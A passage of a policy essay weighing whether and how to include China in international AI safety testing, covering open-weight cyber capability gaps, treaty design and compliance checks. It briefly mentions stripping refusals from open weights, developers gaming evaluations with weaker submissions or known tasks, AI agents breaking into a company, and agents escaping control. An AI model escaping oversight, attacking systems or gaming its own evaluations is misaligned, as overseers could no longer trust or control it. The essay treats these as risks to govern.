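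In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that gap at four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The testers gave each model 70 hacking tasks and a simulated attack on a company network. They looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the hacking tasks, but on the network attack it matched only a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

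Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its index of overall capability by an average of four months since January.

| An equal open-weight model without the safeguard appears | Hospitals repaired by then | Hospitals still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| After 4 months | 400 | 600 |
| After 7 months | 700 | 300 |
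| After 18 months | 1,000 | 0 |
| Never, because Chinese developers adopt a lasting safeguard | 1,000 | 0 |

The engineers need ten months to finish. If the gap is four months, an agreement that delayed the Chinese release by another six would protect 600 hospitals. The same agreement would protect none if the gap is 18 months, because the engineers would already have finished. Faster repairs can partly replace an agreement. If the engineers repaired 150 hospitals a month, 400 would still be exposed after four months and none after seven.

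The example assumes that:

- nobody steals a Western model or gets around its safeguard
- the Chinese model equals the Western ones at this particular kind of attack
- attackers can use it as soon as it appears
- repairs only ever help the hospitals
- the gap of mid-2026 persists

Equal ability at one kind of attack is a strong assumption. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of a stronger Chinese model by the British and American institutes. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. But on 41 tasks based on real flaws in Chrome, it never reached the most severe outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. A model can therefore be a few months behind on average and further behind in the skill an attacker needs most.

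AISI warns that its figure covers only cyber capabilities and does not support inferences about other abilities. The figure therefore does not show that Chinese models are four to seven months behind in, say, helping with biological weapons. The institute also says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

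The measurements could overstate or understate the gap. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated what the open models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch's four months might be closer to eight. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber, so the gap may no longer be narrowing.

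A lag of a few months makes a large difference in hacking ability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose the best closed model can finish a task that takes a human expert ten hours. At that rate, an open model seven months behind can manage a task of about three and a half hours, and one 18 months behind can manage about forty minutes. Defenders with access to closed models can use this lead to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. A hospital in Meridia, the invented state outside the testing network, may not have that access, so the gap protects it less.

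The repairs also carry a risk, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

The last row of the table requires more than a Chinese model that refuses dangerous requests. GLM-5.2 already refuses some. CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open models. But users can often remove refusals from an open-weight model, so a lasting safeguard would require leaving out the dangerous ability or keeping the weights private.

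Even then, the hospitals would be safe only until someone else released an equally capable model. That could be an American company, and including China would not fix the gap in US oversight of open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk so far do not cover open ones.

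Western developers may also be able to lengthen the gap on their own. If Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, as the US security agencies allege, American companies can slow them down by guarding those outputs better. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this kind of training, called distillation, may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyberattacks. A model trained on another model's answers would learn little about subjects the original refuses to discuss.

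### Leaks, propaganda and broken promises

Oliver Dowden defended the closed sessions at Bletchley Park on security grounds, and British officials had reasons to distrust China. Chatham House notes that Britain and its allies blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services jointly warned about China's growing technical capabilities. A delegation that learned how to break a model's safeguards could pass the method on to the same hackers.

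The reply is that the danger comes from particular findings, such as transcripts of successful attacks, and most forms of inclusion would not give a delegation access to them.

Chatham House reports that Liz Truss, in her letter to Rishi Sunak, also objected that Britain should work with its allies rather than "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". An invitation has propaganda value, since Beijing can show its own public and other governments a picture of its delegate among world leaders without changing anything at home.

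But Beijing has also used being left out to its advantage, from China Daily's editorial before Bletchley Park to Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in 2026. It may have gained its best publicity of the summit series in Paris, where it signed the summit statement and Washington did not. Hosts can reduce the publicity value of attending by moving the work into technical meetings, which attract less attention.

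The most serious objection is Truss's prediction that China would not keep its word. The Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations cannot test this prediction, because neither contained a promise specific enough to break. Chinese companies have a poor record on the Seoul commitments, though some companies elsewhere do too. The remedy is to ask for promises that outsiders can check, and checking is fairly easy for open-weight models.

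Another reason to doubt that inclusion would change much is that Chinese developers respond mainly to Beijing. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model in 2026 without any agreement with the West, while China was preparing its own export controls. On this view, foreign governments should focus more on Chinese law and less on summits. But Beijing can relax a domestic rule at any time. An agreement would at least require it to explain itself to other countries, and Beijing could make its own restraint conditional on their adopting matching rules.

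### Does a larger group have to settle for less?

Some who advised against inviting China feared that its participation would weaken any resulting agreement. Political scientists call this the trade-off between breadth and depth: the more members an agreement has, the less it can require of each.

Suppose eleven states vote on how long outsiders may test a frontier model before its release. The strictest state wants 60 days, the next 55, and so on down to 10. If all eleven decide by simple majority, the middle preference, 35 days, wins. If the five strictest states begin without the others, they choose 50 days by the same rule.

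*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) shows why founders might therefore start small and admit other states one after another, according to their preferences. Its model uses two-thirds majorities, which can protect what the founders agreed. In the example, the five founders could admit the next three states and keep their 50 days. Five of the eight members would then prefer a shorter period, but a change would need six votes. A ninth member would supply the sixth vote.

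By this logic, the testing network was right to begin with like-minded states and should admit China once Beijing wants roughly what the members want. But the example treats each state's preference as fixed. Garfinkel and Heim expect China's preference to depend on when it is asked, and think that a China left out at the start will drift further from the founders. If they are right, waiting makes later entry harder for everyone. The evidence since 2023 is mixed. Chinese regulators now describe many of the dangers that ministers discussed in Seoul, but Beijing has also put its diplomatic effort into an organisation of its own.

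Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, disputes the trade-off, showing that it follows from an assumption that all members must adopt an identical policy. If a treaty can set a different level for each member, a reluctant state can accept a lighter duty without reducing anyone else's, and excluding it only loses its contribution. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, did not require all members to reach the same level of emissions. When it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of world consumption of the main ozone-depleting chemicals.

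Adding members may still cause problems later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, examines whether a consensus-based organisation becomes less effective as it gains members, even if a broad membership did no harm at the start. The testing network is small and informal, so a new member with different aims could slow it considerably.

Gilligan's solution suits some AI duties better than others. China could contribute fewer testers than the United States, or report incidents in less detail, and everyone would still benefit. But a rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models doesn't work like an emissions target, where halving emissions still does half the good. If one country allows a release, the whole world can download the model, so the rule has to be the same for every country whose companies can build one.

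Few countries can build frontier AI. The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so an agreement between them would cover most of the danger, much as the Montreal Protocol covered most of the danger it addressed with 29 members. France, Britain and others could join later, before their own developers reached the same level. The choice between broad membership and deep commitments is hardest in a group of ninety, but a rule on dangerous releases could begin with far fewer countries.

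### What the nuclear precedent supports

The United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its Permissive Action Links for locking nuclear weapons out of self-interest. A rogue Soviet officer could have started a war that destroyed American cities, so a lock on any Soviet weapon also protected Americans, even if no American inspector ever saw it. Bucknall and colleagues likewise think rivals could manage some of the new risks from AI by cooperating on safety.

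The same reasoning applies to a reliable way of keeping weapons knowledge out of a model's training data. If an American developer gave this method to Alibaba or DeepSeek, Americans would be safer, because someone using a Chinese open-weight model might attack them.

AI differs from this precedent in two important ways. A Soviet officer could not copy a warhead and remove its lock, whereas anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards by retraining it. Governments also owned the warheads and lost nothing by locking them, while AI companies compete for customers and may lose some if a safeguard makes their model less useful. The precedent is therefore good evidence for giving away safeguards that work during training, but much weaker evidence for joint testing, in which the participants would learn how to defeat each other's safeguards.

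### Four ways to include China

Governments can include China without giving it access to everything. The four designs below differ in what governments share, what they can verify and what could go wrong.

| Design | What governments share | What they can verify | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership of the testing network | Methods, code and logs from joint tests | How each member reached its scores | Sensitive findings leak, or members stop sharing them with anyone |
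| Tiered sessions | Priorities and draft texts with all, sensitive findings with a few | Very little | The real decisions move to the closed sessions, and China rejects them |
| Narrow agreement on a few dangers | Definitions, test methods and results | Whether a released model stays within the agreed limits | Dangers that are not on the list, and models that nobody releases |
| Parallel bodies with an incident channel | Warnings and short accounts of what went wrong | Whether an attack stops after a warning | Governments act only after the damage has begun |

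Full membership in the network would do little for the hospitals in the example. The network's members have no duty to withhold a model, so a Chinese institute could take part in every test while a Chinese company released the dangerous model on schedule. Membership would mainly improve the measurements, and observer status would bring some of that benefit with less risk.

Britain and South Korea tried something like tiered sessions. A better version would include China in discussions of priorities and exclude it only from exchanges of attack methods.

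Parallel bodies with an incident channel are closest to the current arrangement, in which the testing network and Chinese institutions work separately and a US-China channel has no published rules yet. This design requires the least trust from all parties and is useful when an AI agent has escaped and is still running. It cannot help after an open-weight release, because copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

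A narrow agreement is the only one of the four that could directly delay the dangerous release. For example, Washington and Beijing might agree to bar developers in both countries from publishing the weights of any model that completes an agreed network attack in more than one in twenty attempts. Beijing has already proposed a ban on exporting AI with high success rates in writing malicious code. Under an agreement, Beijing would have to specify the test and define a high rate, and Washington would have to accept the same limit for American companies.

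Restricting open models would also hurt the defenders who use them. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument for the most dangerous abilities, but a limit set too low would take useful tools from people who can't afford closed models. According to AISI, one run of its simulated network attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

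On balance, a narrow agreement combined with an incident channel would protect the most people with the least risk of leaks. The agreement would delay dangerous releases, and countries could use the channel to respond to agents that escape anyway. China would not need to join the testing network for either, though its testers and the network's would have to use the same test.

### How governments could check compliance

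The best time to check a model is after its developer offers it online and before the developer publishes the weights. The case of Kimi K3 shows that this is realistic. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive operations. No agreement obliged Moonshot AI to act on this finding in the remaining four days.

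Under the agreement imagined above, a result like Kimi K3's would call for more testing. The model completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is above the limit of one in twenty. But a model whose true success rate is one in twenty would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40 per cent of the time, so the result could easily be luck. Ten successes in 100 attempts would be much stronger evidence that a model exceeds the limit, because a model at the limit would do that well only about 3 per cent of the time. At AISI's estimate of $46 a run for GLM-5.2, 100 attempts would cost about $4,600.

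The developer could still cheat by submitting a weaker version for the test. To prevent this, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights before the test, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the weights are public, any tester can recompute the code and check whether the developer released the model it submitted. Testers should also keep some tasks secret, since a developer that knows the test can train its model to behave well on it.

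A company might object that a rival government's institute will exaggerate the danger. CAISI's mandate includes evaluating "adversary" systems, so Beijing would have some reason to distrust its findings. A Chinese institute could repeat the test on the same version of the model and compare logs with the Americans. If the two still disagreed, they could ask an institute that both already work with, such as Singapore's, to run the test a third time.

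Closed American models are harder to check from Beijing. An American agency could run the agreed test and report the score, but Chinese testers could not repeat it without access, so Beijing would have to give Washington the kind of trust that Truss refused to give Beijing. Singapore could help too, by running secret tasks written in China on a model hosted in the United States and reporting only the number of successes. The limit in the example applies only to published weights, so these checks would matter mainly if the two governments extended their agreement to closed models.

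None of these checks would reveal a model that a company or an army keeps to itself. Such a model might still escape from a test or help its owner attack someone. To address that danger, governments would have to rely on domestic rules that make developers report what happens inside their laboratories, and on each other's willingness to communicate.
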